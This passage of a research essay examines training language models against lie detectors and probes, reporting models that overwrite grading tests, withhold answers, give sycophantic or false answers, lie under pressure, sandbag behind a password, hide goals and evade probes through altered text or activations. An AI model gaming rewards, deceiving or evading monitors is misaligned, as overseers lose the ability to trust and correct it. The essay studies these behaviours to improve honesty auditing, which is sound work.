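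This is withholding, and it began well before the answers became useless. Mistral originally answered 91% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, but only 67% at the checkpoint the researchers selected, before the long runs. As with the frozen self-certainty scorer, the policy could still find text that scored well for the wrong reasons. The on-topic requirement in *Features as Rewards* offers some protection against this, but nobody has tested it in a long run.

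Both papers come from Goodfire, which sells interpretability work and so has a commercial interest in the method's success. Fel and colleagues report failures of the method, but the hallucination results still need replication from outside the company.

### Penalizing reward hacking

Researchers associated with Nanda have tested probe penalties on reward hacking, in which a policy exploits a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task. Reward hacking isn't the same as lying, but here it creates a strong incentive to evade the probe.

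*Steering RL Training* (2025), a project that Nanda and Josh Engels advised, trained Qwen3-4B to solve programming problems. The model could also earn the full reward by overwriting the tests that graded it. Without intervention, it learned to do this within about 80 to 100 steps, and after training it cheated on 79% of problems. The researchers then subtracted a penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution whenever a probe flagged a response. They did not pass gradients through the probe.

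With the probe penalty, reward hacking was 0% in all three runs, although the probe classified only about 80% of responses correctly during training. A simulated monitor with 90% accuracy did worse. Reward hacking averaged 15% across its three runs and took over in one of them. *Steering RL Training* suggests that the probe may have been detecting early signs of hacking. But with only three runs, the penalty could still be unreliable. If it failed in 63% of runs, three successes in a row would still occur about 5% of the time.

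*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) repeated the experiment with ten runs per setting and twice as many steps. This time most runs ended in reward hacking despite the probe. The probes' training data also differed. The 2025 probe was trained on examples of this hack on held-out problems from the same dataset, while the standard 2026 probe was trained on other tasks, as a developer's would be if nobody had yet seen the hack.

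Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from three earlier runs of the same task, and using its scores as a penalty suppressed hacking. When they repeated those three runs with the penalty, the policy's activations showed no sign of evasion. But on seven new runs, the probe's scores, on a 0-to-1 scale, were on average 0.32 lower for the trained policy than for the original model. Training had partly hidden hacking from the probe, even though hacking hadn't become the policy's main behaviour. A low rate of bad behaviour therefore isn't enough to show that a probe still works.

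In the runs with the standard probe, the policy first evaded the probe by changing its text. Evasion through its activations followed once hacking was common. This happened with the probe's reading used only as a reward, without gradients through the probe. Wong and colleagues contrast this result with earlier findings by Taufeeque and colleagues. The probe in these runs read the policy's own activations, which most developers would probably prefer because it avoids running another model. Reading a frozen copy's activations instead would have blocked the evasion through activations but not the evasion through text.

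### How accurate a penalty has to be

A simple calculation shows how much accuracy a penalty needs if the monitor's errors are random. In the programming task, code that compiles earns 0.5 and passing the tests earns another 3. Suppose the penalty is 3, the monitor is right with probability a, and an honest attempt solves 35% of problems. The expected rewards are then

$$\text{hacking: } 3.5-3a, \qquad \text{honest attempt: } 0.5+0.35\times 3-3(1-a).$$

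At 90% accuracy, hacking gets a reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25, as Wong and colleagues also calculate. The rewards are equal at 82.5% accuracy, and below that hacking gets more. If the policy could solve half the problems, that threshold would fall to 75%. This is one reason to start with easier problems, and Wong and colleagues found less hacking on an easier dataset, with or without a monitor.

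Real probes performed worse than simulated monitors with similar accuracy. A probe tends to make the same mistakes on the same kinds of response, which a policy can learn to exploit, whereas random errors have no such pattern. Wong and colleagues therefore argue that accuracy measured before training is a poor guide to how well a probe will work as a reward, and that developers should also look for probes whose errors don't follow a pattern.

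The strength of the penalty involves a similar trade-off. Small or infrequent penalties didn't stop the hacking. Large ones suppressed it more often, but also led the policy to evade the probe more often by changing its activations. When the penalty grew with the probe's score and had twice the weight of the reward for correctness, the policy ended up giving only wrong answers in 40% of runs.

Screening removes flagged responses from training instead of penalizing them. It completely stopped policies from evading the probe through their activations, but some policies still learned to hack in ways the probe missed. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) penalizes unwanted behaviour by combining internal scores for it with the reward before GRPO compares responses within a group. It reports that this reduced hacking more than a penalty from a language-model judge did.

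### When the reward pays for falsehoods

Wong and colleagues also built two tasks in which the hack was a false or sycophantic answer. In one, the policy answered medical questions from patients who suggested a diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. Agreeing with the physician's answer earned 1 point, and agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion earned 0.5. A standard probe penalty didn't reduce sycophancy. Lowering the detection threshold, using easier questions and replacing the penalty with screening cut the sycophancy rate by 22.4 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the reward for agreeing with patients. The rate of correct answers fell by only 1.2 percentage points.

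In the other task, the policy wrote biographies and earned reward for the number of facts, the share that were true and overall quality. It learned to add more facts but became less accurate. The standard probe again had no effect, and the best version of the probe reduced the behaviour by only about 9 points. A strong language-model judge with a low threshold reduced it by 86 points. The probe had detected 68% of the bad examples in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged as the policy learned to hack the reward.

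These results seem to conflict with *Features as Rewards*, where training with probe rewards made long factual answers more accurate, but the two experiments differ in important ways. Prasad and colleagues trained their probes on Gemma's own answers to similar questions, scored one claim at a time, and took the reward from a frozen copy of the model. Wong and colleagues' standard probe was trained on other data, scored whole responses, and took its readings from the policy as it changed during training.

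How well a probe works as a reward also depends on the rest of the reward. Prasad and colleagues' reward gave no extra credit for false claims, so the model could raise its score by correcting an error just as well as by disguising it, and correcting it may have been easier. The biography reward rose with every added claim, true or false. Nanda points out that training usually takes the easiest route, so a probe only has to be harder to fool than the intended behaviour is to learn. If the rest of the reward favours falsehoods, honesty becomes relatively less rewarding and the model has a stronger incentive to fool the probe. Before adding a probe, a trainer should estimate how much an undetected falsehood would raise the rest of the reward, and change that part first if possible.

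## Telling honest reporting from withholding and detector evasion

Someone who receives a model after any of this training may have to work out which of the four outcomes occurred. A better score on the training signal isn't enough to tell, because all four outcomes can produce one. In an invented example, each model answers 100 factual questions in prompts like those used in training, some of which give it a reason to lie. The original model gets 60 right and 40 wrong, and the lie detector used in training flags 30 of the 40 errors. Models A, B and C come from three different training runs.

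| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of attempts right | Errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 30 |
| A | 70 | 10 | 20 | 87.5% | about 8 |
| B | 40 | 5 | 55 | 88.9% | about 4 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 2 |

The flags for A and B are calculated assuming that the detector still catches three quarters of errors. Judged by flags alone, C is the best of the three and A is the worst, even though C makes as many errors as the original and only A gives more right answers than before.

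### Counting right, wrong and declined answers

The tester should start by scoring the answers against a source outside the model, such as reference works or human checkers, but not the source of the training labels. This check exposes C at once, since C still gets 40 questions wrong. But the scores don't show whether a wrong answer is a lie or an honest mistake, and the check doesn't work when nobody knows the answer.

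Next, the tester should count right, wrong and declined answers separately. B got a slightly larger share of its attempts right than A, but with only 45 attempts for B and 80 for A, the difference could easily be chance. The counts differ much more, since A gained 10 right answers and B lost 20. If one error does as much harm as L right answers do good, A scores 70 − 10L and B scores 40 − 5L, so B is better only if L is above 6.

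B's lost answers suggest withholding. To check, the tester can ask B for its best guess on each of the 55 declined questions, sampling several answers to each. Consistently correct answers would confirm withholding, while widely varying guesses would mean B had good reason to decline.

A could also be withholding answers without the totals showing it. The totals fit a model that learned to decline 20 questions it used to get wrong, but also one that began declining 20 it used to get right and corrected 30 errors. Comparing A's answers with the original model's on each question would show which happened. Vague answers need their own category, because an answer like "He is a celebrated musician" contains no error and a careless grader would count it as right. For long answers, the tester can count claims instead, as several of the experiments above did.

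Published results also show why a single accuracy figure isn't enough. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model is more accurate overall than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but hallucinates factual claims slightly more often. Both can happen if a model declines to answer less often. For example, a model that goes from 60 right, 10 wrong and 30 declined to 68 right, 12 wrong and 20 declined is more accurate but makes more errors. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Counting right, wrong and declined answers wouldn't reveal this, because a lucky guess counts as right.

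### A held-out detector and a fresh probe

A held-out detector can help show which errors are lies. It must not have been used in training, including to choose which version of the model to keep, and it is more informative if it works differently from the training detector.

One easy option is to have the model judge a quoted transcript of its own answer. Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tried this on five kinds of dishonest model behaviour, three of them in models trained to lie or conceal something. The average AUROC was 0.82, or 0.88 when the judge was a version of the model with extra honesty training. The researchers had trained their models to lie but not to defend the lies in other contexts, so a model that lies more consistently might go undetected.

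If the held-out detector flags about 30 of C's errors, C hasn't become more honest and the training detector is missing its lies. If it flags only a few, the result is ambiguous, because the two detectors may share a weakness or C may now represent its wrong answers as true. Either way, the held-out detector's results don't show why the training detector stopped flagging C's errors. C may have learned to tell lies that the training detector misses, or training may have changed the model's activations so much that that detector no longer works on them.

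Training a fresh probe on C can separate these two explanations. The tester asks C questions it can answer, tells it to answer some honestly and lie on others, and trains a new probe on part of the results. The tester then uses the known lies in the rest to test the old detector.

| Old detector on known lies | Fresh probe on C's 40 errors | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Misses most | Flags about 30 | The old detector no longer reads the changed model |
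| Catches most | Flags about 30 | C's own lies evade the old detector |
| Catches most | Flags few | C's lies evade both probes, or C now represents its errors as true |

The top row could also be evasion if training changed the activations because the change raised the reward. To check, the tester can train another copy of the original model without the detector in the reward. If the old detector also fails on that copy, ordinary training is enough to explain the failure. The top row can't occur if the training detector read a frozen copy of the model, because the frozen copy's activations depend only on the text.

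Like any probe, a fresh one may miss lies unlike those in its training data. Wang and colleagues' instruction-pair probe on Claude Haiku 3.5 had an AUROC of 0.696 on role-playing lies, compared with 0.964 in Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' work on Llama 3.3 70B. Reading only the last token raised the best result on Haiku to 0.816, but the probes transferred poorly to another Haiku model's lies about its hidden goal. The tester should therefore build a probe in the same way for the original model. If that probe flags about 30 of the original's errors, finding nothing in C with a fresh probe is much stronger evidence that C isn't lying.

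### Asking with and without pressure

The tester can also look for lies without a detector by asking the same questions with and without a reason to lie. Suppose the original model gets 90 of the 100 questions right when the tester removes the incentives from the prompts. It could then have correctly answered 30 of the 40 questions it had got wrong, which fits the detector's 30 flags. If C also gets 90 right without the incentives, it can still answer those 30 correctly, and its false answers to them are lies.

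Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark applies this comparison to 1,500 examples, each built around a checkable fact such as the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt gives the model a task, such as writing a press statement, in which a false answer would serve some purpose. The model also answers a neutral question about the same fact three times and, for yes-or-no facts, answers two related questions. If the neutral answers agree, they count as its belief. A language model extracts the claim from each response, and a program compares the claim made under pressure with the belief. If the tested model avoids a clear claim under pressure, or has no consistent belief, the example counts as neither honest nor a lie.

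When honesty was scored separately from accuracy, models trained with more computing tended to be more accurate but less honest. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. The paper lists lie rates for ten models, ranging from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, and no model was clearly honest in more than 46% of cases. The researchers also asked GPT-4o a follow-up question that removed the pressure to lie. Its answers about whether it had lied matched the benchmark's label 83.6% of the time.

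Newer models score much better. On Scale Labs' *MASK*, a leaderboard that uses 500 private examples, the top score is 96.28%, and Claude Sonnet 4 in its thinking mode scores 95.33%. The top score has barely risen since September 2025, when it was 96.13% on an earlier version, Scale AI's *MASK*. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an Anthropic system card, reports scores of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6.

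xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports that Grok 4.5 was dishonest in 0.67% of cases and Grok 4.6 in 1.90%. An older xAI model, Grok Code Fast 1, had a rate of 71.9%, above the company's own limit of 50%, as *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out. The new figures come from xAI's revised version of the test, which doesn't count a falsehood as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. Nobody can tell from these numbers how much of the fall comes from the models and how much from the scoring.

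The leaderboard also has a scoring problem that matters for a model like B. It scores each model by the share of examples in which the model doesn't lie, so a model that avoided every question would score 100%. Scale Labs says that evasive answers and missing beliefs make up about 25% to 35% of responses. If that range holds for the top model, it stated its belief in only about 61% to 71% of cases.

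In an online discussion of MASK, a commenter suggested leaving out evasions and comparing honest answers with lies. Ren and colleagues replied that an appendix has a similar score, which leaves out examples where the model has no belief but keeps evasions. Neither score would identify withholding, so a tester should report the shares of honest answers, lies and evasions separately. Even then, MASK only covers false statements, so a model that misleads by leaving out an important fact can pass.

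High scores are also hard to compare. The automatic labels agreed with human ones on 86.4% of 150 validation examples, and the remaining 13.6% is a large error rate for comparing models that lie in 4% and 6% of cases. The people who wrote the pressure prompts tested them on 2024 models, such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, and newer models may respond to different pressures.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Ren and colleagues tried to make their prompts realistic, for example by avoiding invented names such as "ABC Company", but a tester should also check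 answers from ordinary use.

Inspect Evals' *MASK* provides code to run the benchmark on a model that isn't on any leaderboard, though access to the dataset is restricted. A tester can also write neutral and pressured versions of other questions. Wang and colleagues did this with a stricter rule. They sampled twenty answers to the neutral version of each question and kept only questions the model got right at least 75% of the time. They counted the model as honest on a question if its accuracy fell by less than 20 percentage points under pressure. Repeated sampling makes it less likely that one unlucky answer will be mistaken for a lie.

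### Repeating the checks on unfamiliar topics

A model can pass all these checks on the subjects it trained on and still fail elsewhere. The tester should therefore repeat them with new subjects and also with new reasons to lie. Wang and colleagues' study shows how much the results can vary. Its five settings were:

| Setting | What the model does |
|---|---|
| MASK | Claude Sonnet 3.7 misstates facts under pressure |
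| Harm pressure | Claude Sonnet 3.7 picks wrong answers when the prompt implies that the user will misuse the right one |
| Password lock | A version trained to be worse at mathematics unless the prompt contains a password |
| Secret instruction | A version trained to follow encrypted instructions and deny knowing about them |
| Hidden goal | A version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit flaws in reward models, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this |

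Wang and colleagues tested whether general methods could make these models honest without training them on the settings themselves. The most effective training used prompts that encouraged deception, each paired with an honest reply. It raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that asked for complete honesty raised it to 65%.

Results varied widely around the average. Training and prompting combined reached about 80% or more on MASK, harm pressure and the secret instruction. In the password-lock setting, they recovered 58% of the unlocked model's performance. Progress was smallest on the hidden goal, where honesty training alone reached 36% and prompting alone reached 10%. A tester who used only MASK would have greatly overestimated how well these methods work on the hidden goal.

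Testing on new topics can't rule out rare lies either. If a tester finds no lies in 300 questions, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, and the questions may not cover the situations in which the model lies.

### When training has changed the belief

Suppose C gets only 60 questions right when asked neutrally, and its wrong answers are the same as before. The detectors are then correct not to flag C, because it says what it represents as true. On a test like MASK, its honesty score would be 100%, compared with 70% for the original model, which lied on 30 questions. But its accuracy would be 60%, compared with the original's 90%. If honesty rises while accuracy falls, that is a sign that training has changed what the model believes.

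Comparing C with a saved copy of the original model helps show where C's errors came from. If the original gave the right neutral answer to 30 questions and C now gives a consistent wrong one, training probably changed those beliefs. On the 10 questions that both get wrong, the mistakes predate training, though training may have reinforced them. Those 10 errors can be found only by checking the answers against outside facts.

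A model may have learned to give the same falsehood whenever the question comes up, so consistent neutral answers don't prove belief. The tester should also set tasks that depend on the fact without asking for it. A model that really represents Yo-Yo Ma as a flutist should put him in the woodwind section of an imaginary orchestra and recommend his recordings to someone learning the flute.

Wang and colleagues faced this problem with the password-locked model, which gets mathematics wrong by default instead of under some special pressure. They considered that it might believe its wrong answers, or hold different beliefs in different contexts. Three findings suggest that it generally recognised its errors, although they call the evidence "significant—but not definitive":

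When the researchers quoted the model's solutions back to it without the password and asked about false statements, its verdicts had an AUROC of 0.87. In a related appendix experiment with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the judge, the AUROC started at only 0.64, so the strength of this evidence depends on the set-up.

The researchers had the model continue the conversation by writing the user's next message and then its own reply. It admitted to an error in 77% of conversations with a wrong solution, but also in 40% of those with a correct one. If half of the solutions were wrong, about a third of its admissions would be mistaken.

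General honesty training and honesty prompts improved the model's mathematics without the password. Neither contained any mathematics, so the model must already have been able to do better. Adding random noise to the activations, which can't teach mathematics either, also worked very well on this model. Honesty training had a clearly larger effect than training on code, instructions or web text, which suggests that it did more than disrupt what the model had learned about lying, as any further training might.

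Recovering lost answers is the most useful of these tests for C. If honesty training on unrelated subjects brings back many of the 30 right answers, C still had the knowledge and its beliefs had not been fully overwritten. An easier method is to ask several times with a prompt that encourages honesty. In four of Wang and colleagues' five settings, four such attempts were more likely to produce at least one honest answer than a single attempt by the specially trained model. But guessing can produce the same result. A model that answers yes-or-no questions at random has a 94% chance of being right at least once in four attempts, so the tester needs questions with many possible answers.

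Failure to recover an answer is much weaker evidence that a belief has changed. The model with the hidden goal could reveal it in some circumstances, such as when the researchers had it write as a character other than the assistant, but after honesty training alone it was honest only 36% of the time. Some of its other answers may reflect ignorance, because Wang and colleagues don't know how well it understood its own goal. But a tester who relied on honesty training alone could easily mistake its lies for sincere mistakes.

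## Whether to train on a detector or keep it for auditing

The checks in the previous section require a detector that was not used in training. A developer with one good lie detector must therefore choose between using its scores in the reward and saving it to audit the finished model. Researchers disagree sharply about this choice, and their arguments apply to any method that reads a model's internals.

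### "The Most Forbidden Technique"

In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made the basic objection to training against a detector of unwanted thoughts. In a passage that *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes, he argues that this training partly makes such thoughts rarer and partly makes them harder to detect. Both effects lower the detector's score, so the reward favors both.

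Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, turned the objection into a rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). He says that developers should train a model only on its output, and not on what they learn by studying how it produced that output. If a model says that Yo-Yo Ma plays the flute, developers could penalize the false sentence, but they shouldn't train on the verdict of a lie detector that reads the activations behind it. They need such techniques to find out when a model is misbehaving, and training on a technique teaches the model to defeat it.

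Both arguments are applications of Goodhart's law. A lie detector works because lies and truths usually produce different activations in the examples researchers tested. Training on the detector favours any response that scores well, including lies that don't produce the usual pattern, and longer training can produce more of these exceptions. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Story So Far* calls punishing a model for using a concept such as dishonesty the "dumbest possible strategy" for getting practical value out of interpretability.

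A reply to Neel Nanda's essay *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* explains why activations might deserve special protection. A developer who trains on a model's behaviour can still look for bad intentions in its written chain of thought. If training has distorted the chain of thought too, the developer can look at the activations. But if training on activations removes the signs of bad behaviour, the model may only have learned to disguise its activations, and the developer has no deeper level to check.

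The same commenter worries that the burden of proof falls on a technique's critics. Developers tend to adopt a useful technique unless someone has already shown that it makes models hide their misbehaviour. The commenter expects them to adopt a probe that seems to solve reward hacking, even if they have no held-out detector to confirm that it does.

### Selection among 32 responses

The selection argument in *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* applies to lies as well as to reward hacking. If 16 of 32 responses are lies and a detector flags 95% of the lies and none of the truths, the unflagged responses are 16 truths and, on average, 0.8 lies. About 95% of the responses that training reinforces are therefore truthful.

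Over a long run, the result depends on what the missed lies earn. The earlier formula for training under a KL penalty extends to several kinds of response, with the best policy giving each kind k a share of

$$p_k^*=\frac{p_k\,e^{r_k/\beta}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{r_j/\beta}},$$

where p_k is its share before training, r_k is its reward, and the sum runs over all the kinds. In this example, truths start at 50%, missed lies at 2.5% and caught lies at 47.5%. A truth earns 1 and a caught lie −1. The table shows what happens if a missed lie earns the same as a truth, and if it earns 2, as in Cundy and Gleave's experiments. The remaining responses are lies that the detector catches.

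| Penalty strength | Truths, if a missed lie earns 1 | Missed lies, earning 1 | Truths, if a missed lie earns 2 | Missed lies, earning 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 2.5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| β = 1 | 85% | 4% | 79% | 11% |
| β = 0.5 | 94% | 5% | 72% | 27% |
| β = 0.2 | 95% | 5% | 12% | 88% |
| β = 0.1 | 95% | 5% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

When lying brings no extra reward, training cuts lies from half of all responses to about 5%. But the detector misses nearly all the remaining lies, so its TPR on this model falls from 95% to almost zero. Training has made the model more honest but left the detector nearly useless for auditing it, as Yudkowsky's argument predicts.

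When a missed lie earns more than a truth, the policy at first becomes more truthful. At β = 1, the share of truths has risen from 50% to 79%, and a developer might conclude that the method works. With a weaker penalty, missed lies come to outnumber truths. An unflagged response had a 95% chance of being true before training, but has only a 0.1% chance at β = 0.1, although the detector hasn't changed.

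The table is closer to a worst case than a forecast because it rests on two assumptions. The first is that the missed lies have something in common that the policy can learn to repeat. If the detector instead missed one lie in twenty at random, every kind of lie would earn less than the truth on average, and training would remove almost all of them. The second is that the reward matches the detector's verdicts exactly. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, the verdicts reached the policy only through labels and a reward model, and the GRPO policy was mostly honest at the same TPR.

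The essay acknowledges that its argument would probably fail against a superintelligence that reasoned about how to subvert the probe. It describes this as very difficult, much like deliberately fooling a brain scanner that detects lies with 99.9% accuracy.

### Arguments for training on internals

In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, published in February 2026, Nanda points out that all training optimises a proxy for what developers want. Developers already reward good behaviour, although this can teach a model only to look good. He sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on internals. He thinks whether to train on internals depends on facts that researchers don't yet know.

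He also thinks developers could use a model's internals to specify goals that are hard to specify through outputs. For example, a developer may want to know whether a model acted well for the right reasons, or only because it knew someone was watching. The output can be the same in both cases, so a reward based on outputs can't favour one over the other.

Nanda doubts that keeping detectors out of training protects auditing as much as critics believe. He says he doesn't trust any existing lie detector, and he considers Anthropic's use of interpretability in its published safety assessments experimental. Reserving a detector for audits has little value if it is too unreliable to use in them. But an unreliable detector also makes a poor training reward, which is a reason to build better detectors before deciding how to use them.

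His answer to the held-out-test argument is that "internals" covers many tools. If training defeats a simple probe, a more complex probe or an activation oracle (a language model that answers questions about another model's activations) might still work. As he expected, a new probe could replace a defeated one in Fel and colleagues' experiments. But fitting a new lie detector requires labeled examples of the model's lies, and nobody has labels for the lies a developer most needs to catch.

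The comments on the essay also include a disagreement about which kind of training does the most damage. One commenter expects a plain reward to be worse than passing gradients through the probe, because gradients might defeat only that probe, while a policy that learns from rewards might find a form of evasion that works on many probes. Fel and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, although Wong and colleagues found that a plain reward can also lead to evasion through activations.

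Another commenter notes that many reward models are probes, because they compute a score from the activations of a network's final layer. Developers have trained on such scores for years without obviously making models' internals unreadable. The comparison is imperfect because a reward model is usually a separate network from the policy, which makes it more like a probe on a frozen copy of the policy than a probe on the policy's own activations.

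FAR.AI's Deception Team argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (March 2026) that models find it harder to hide information from probes than from monitors that read their outputs, at least in typical reinforcement learning. Learning entirely new internal representations late in training is difficult, and suppressing existing ones tends to make a model less capable. Typical training also puts less pressure on activations than on outputs. Adding a probe's score to the reward increases the pressure on activations, so this last point is strongest for probes kept out of the reward.

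FAR.AI trained a model to use the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics and to deny having this goal unless the user gave a password. A monitor that questioned the model got convincing denials. When a model lies this consistently, its activations may be the only direct evidence of the lie, and training on them could remove that evidence. FAR.AI says that research hasn't yet shown lie detectors to be robust enough for shaping a model's alignment during training.

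### Giving training less to fight

Goodfire defends training on internals in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. It agrees that simply passing gradients through a probe will teach the model to fool the probe, but says that better methods can avoid working against what the model learns from its training data. In its example, a model trained on mathematics solutions written in the voice of a pirate gets better at mathematics but also starts to talk like a pirate.

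Goodfire's approach has three steps:

1. A tool splits the update from each piece of text into parts that correspond to recognisable features, such as arithmetic or pirate speech.
2. A person, or a language model with written principles, chooses which of these lessons the model should learn.
3. A training algorithm keeps the chosen parts and leaves out the rest.

Simply deleting the pirate direction from each update doesn't work, because the data still reward pirate speech and the model learns another way to produce it. Goodfire says other algorithms avoid this problem. To train for honesty, a developer might use a clearly written reply that praises Yo-Yo Ma's flute playing, so that the model learns to write clearly without also learning to agree with the user.

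This would remove the incentive to lie instead of punishing the resulting lies, so the model would have less reason to evade a detector. But developers can leave out only the lessons that their tools identify correctly, and a tendency to please users could also spread through features with harmless labels. Goodfire says that its current techniques mostly work on relatively simple behaviours, and that interpretability tools must track features as they change during training.

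Steven Byrnes, in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, accepts the standard objection for language models but thinks the human brain safely does something similar to training on a detector. People can feel good because they believe a distant friend is happy, so the brain's reward responds to a belief. In his simplified account, wrong predictions change beliefs while rewards change desires, so the reward doesn't directly teach the brain to hide its beliefs from the reward system.

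Language models don't have this separation. The same weights store a model's knowledge and its tendencies, and reinforcement learning can change both. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model provides part of the separation, because the reward can't alter the activations that the probe reads. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* rates Byrnes's design as safer than a frozen copy, but likely to be hard to build with language models.

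Even Byrnes's design wouldn't prevent all evasion. He notes that if the system happens to find a way to deceive without triggering the alarm, the reward will make it do so more often. Separating beliefs from rewards keeps the reward from directly creating such a plan, but the detector already misses the 2.5% of lies shown in the table before training begins.

### Splitting the detectors, or training once

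Goodfire suggests using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. It says this would still let interpretability serve as a test set for models, an idea it cites from Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Training tools must use little compute because they run constantly, whereas audits are rare and can use slower, more thorough tools, such as activation oracles.

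Training on one detector and auditing with another helps only if the two have different weaknesses. Suppose that training with the first leaves only the 5% of lies that it misses. A second detector that independently misses 5% of lies will catch 95% of those that remain, but one that misses the same lies as the first will catch none. Goodfire acknowledges that the most successful current tools share an assumption about how models represent information, which limits how different they can be. It also describes all of its proposed solutions as hypothetical until they have been tested much more.

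*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes training on a detector only once, because repeated rounds would work like natural selection. Each round would remove the bad behaviour that the detector catches, further training would produce more, and eventually only well-hidden bad behaviour would survive. The post also proposes that developers evaluate the version from before the detector training and release it alongside the new one. This protects the evaluation, but auditing the old version can't reveal problems that the last round of training introduced.

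Commenters on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* add two suggestions. One is to start training on a detector once it has lost its value as a held-out test. The other is to use a detector for diagnosis. When a probe shows that reward hacking is increasing, the developer stops the run, finds and fixes the faulty training tasks, and restarts from an earlier point. Developers could use the same procedure to find prompts or graders that reward falsehoods. No update rewards the model for lowering the probe's score, but the developer would still miss any hacking that the probe doesn't detect.

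Keeping a detector for auditing doesn't fully protect it from selection either. Suppose a developer trains a model without the detector, audits it, discards it if it fails and starts again. In a simple calculation by another commenter, a share p_c of runs produce a misaligned model that the audit catches, and a share p_u produce one that it misses. The model that eventually passes is misaligned with probability

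$$\frac{p_u}{1-p_c}.$$

If half of all runs produce a dishonest model and the audit catches 95% of these, 4.8% of the models that pass are dishonest (0.025/0.525). This matches the final share of lies in the table when missed lies earn nothing extra, because both calculations remove whatever the detector catches. By this measure, training on the detector is better only if it leaves less than a 4.8% chance of undetected dishonesty. The essay's writer objects to the comparison because a real model can be honest in some situations and dishonest in others, and what matters is how training changes the balance.

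The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, but a developer would probably change the training after a failed audit. FAR.AI regards this as a major benefit of lie detectors, because developers could find and correct failures as they do in other areas of machine learning. But Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that selecting against the reward hacking developers observe may favour kinds they don't observe. Each round of auditing and changing the training therefore makes the detector somewhat less useful, although a few rounds apply far less selection pressure than thousands of reinforcement-learning updates.

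OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra shows how this can arise. Internal tests had found, among other problems, that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hopes to do more reinforcement learning on the same base model. The tests worked as an audit, but if OpenAI uses them again to choose among later versions, a pass will be somewhat weaker evidence of honesty than a pass on new tests.

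### What developers say they do

OpenAI has a policy against directly grading a model's chain of thought during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* explains that a model rewarded for well-behaved reasoning might omit incriminating thoughts and still misbehave. Baker and colleagues (2025) showed in *CoT Monitoring* that training against a chain-of-thought monitor can make a model hide its intentions.

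OpenAI later discovered that it had accidentally broken this policy. An automated system found that graders had seen the chain of thought in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear sign that the reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, but said it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with this analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

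In September 2026, OpenAI proposed guidelines for safer reinforcement learning. One is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, The Indian Express reports in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover training but not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

Anthropic has made similar mistakes. According to Redwood Research, a technical error exposed the chain of thought to the reward in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Redwood adds that Anthropic doesn't rely much on the chain of thought in its current risk assessments, so protecting it wasn't a top priority.

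Redwood suggests simple ways to catch such errors. Someone could read 100 random examples of exactly what the reward function receives. If 8% of all examples contain the chain of thought, the chance of finding at least one is above 99.9%. For an error that affects 0.01% of examples, the chance is only about 1%. A more sensitive check is to change only the chain of thought and see whether the reward changes. A developer could also change a held-out lie detector's scores to confirm that they don't affect the reward.

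However, keeping the chain of thought away from graders may not fully protect it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood suspects that most of the pressure on Anthropic's models to leave things out of their reasoning comes from training on their answers, which changes the reasoning too because the models don't sharply distinguish between the two. Training can also weaken a detector that was never part of the reward, as happened to Cooney and colleagues' "did you lie?" probe. Mowshowitz's rule removes the direct incentive to evade a detector, but a developer who follows it still has to check that the detector works on the finished model.

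OpenAI's policy on the chain of thought doesn't settle whether a probe's score may enter the reward, but the company does use probes to monitor training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that read activations at every token a model produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The monitoring system adds an estimated 20% to the compute used by the activity it covers.

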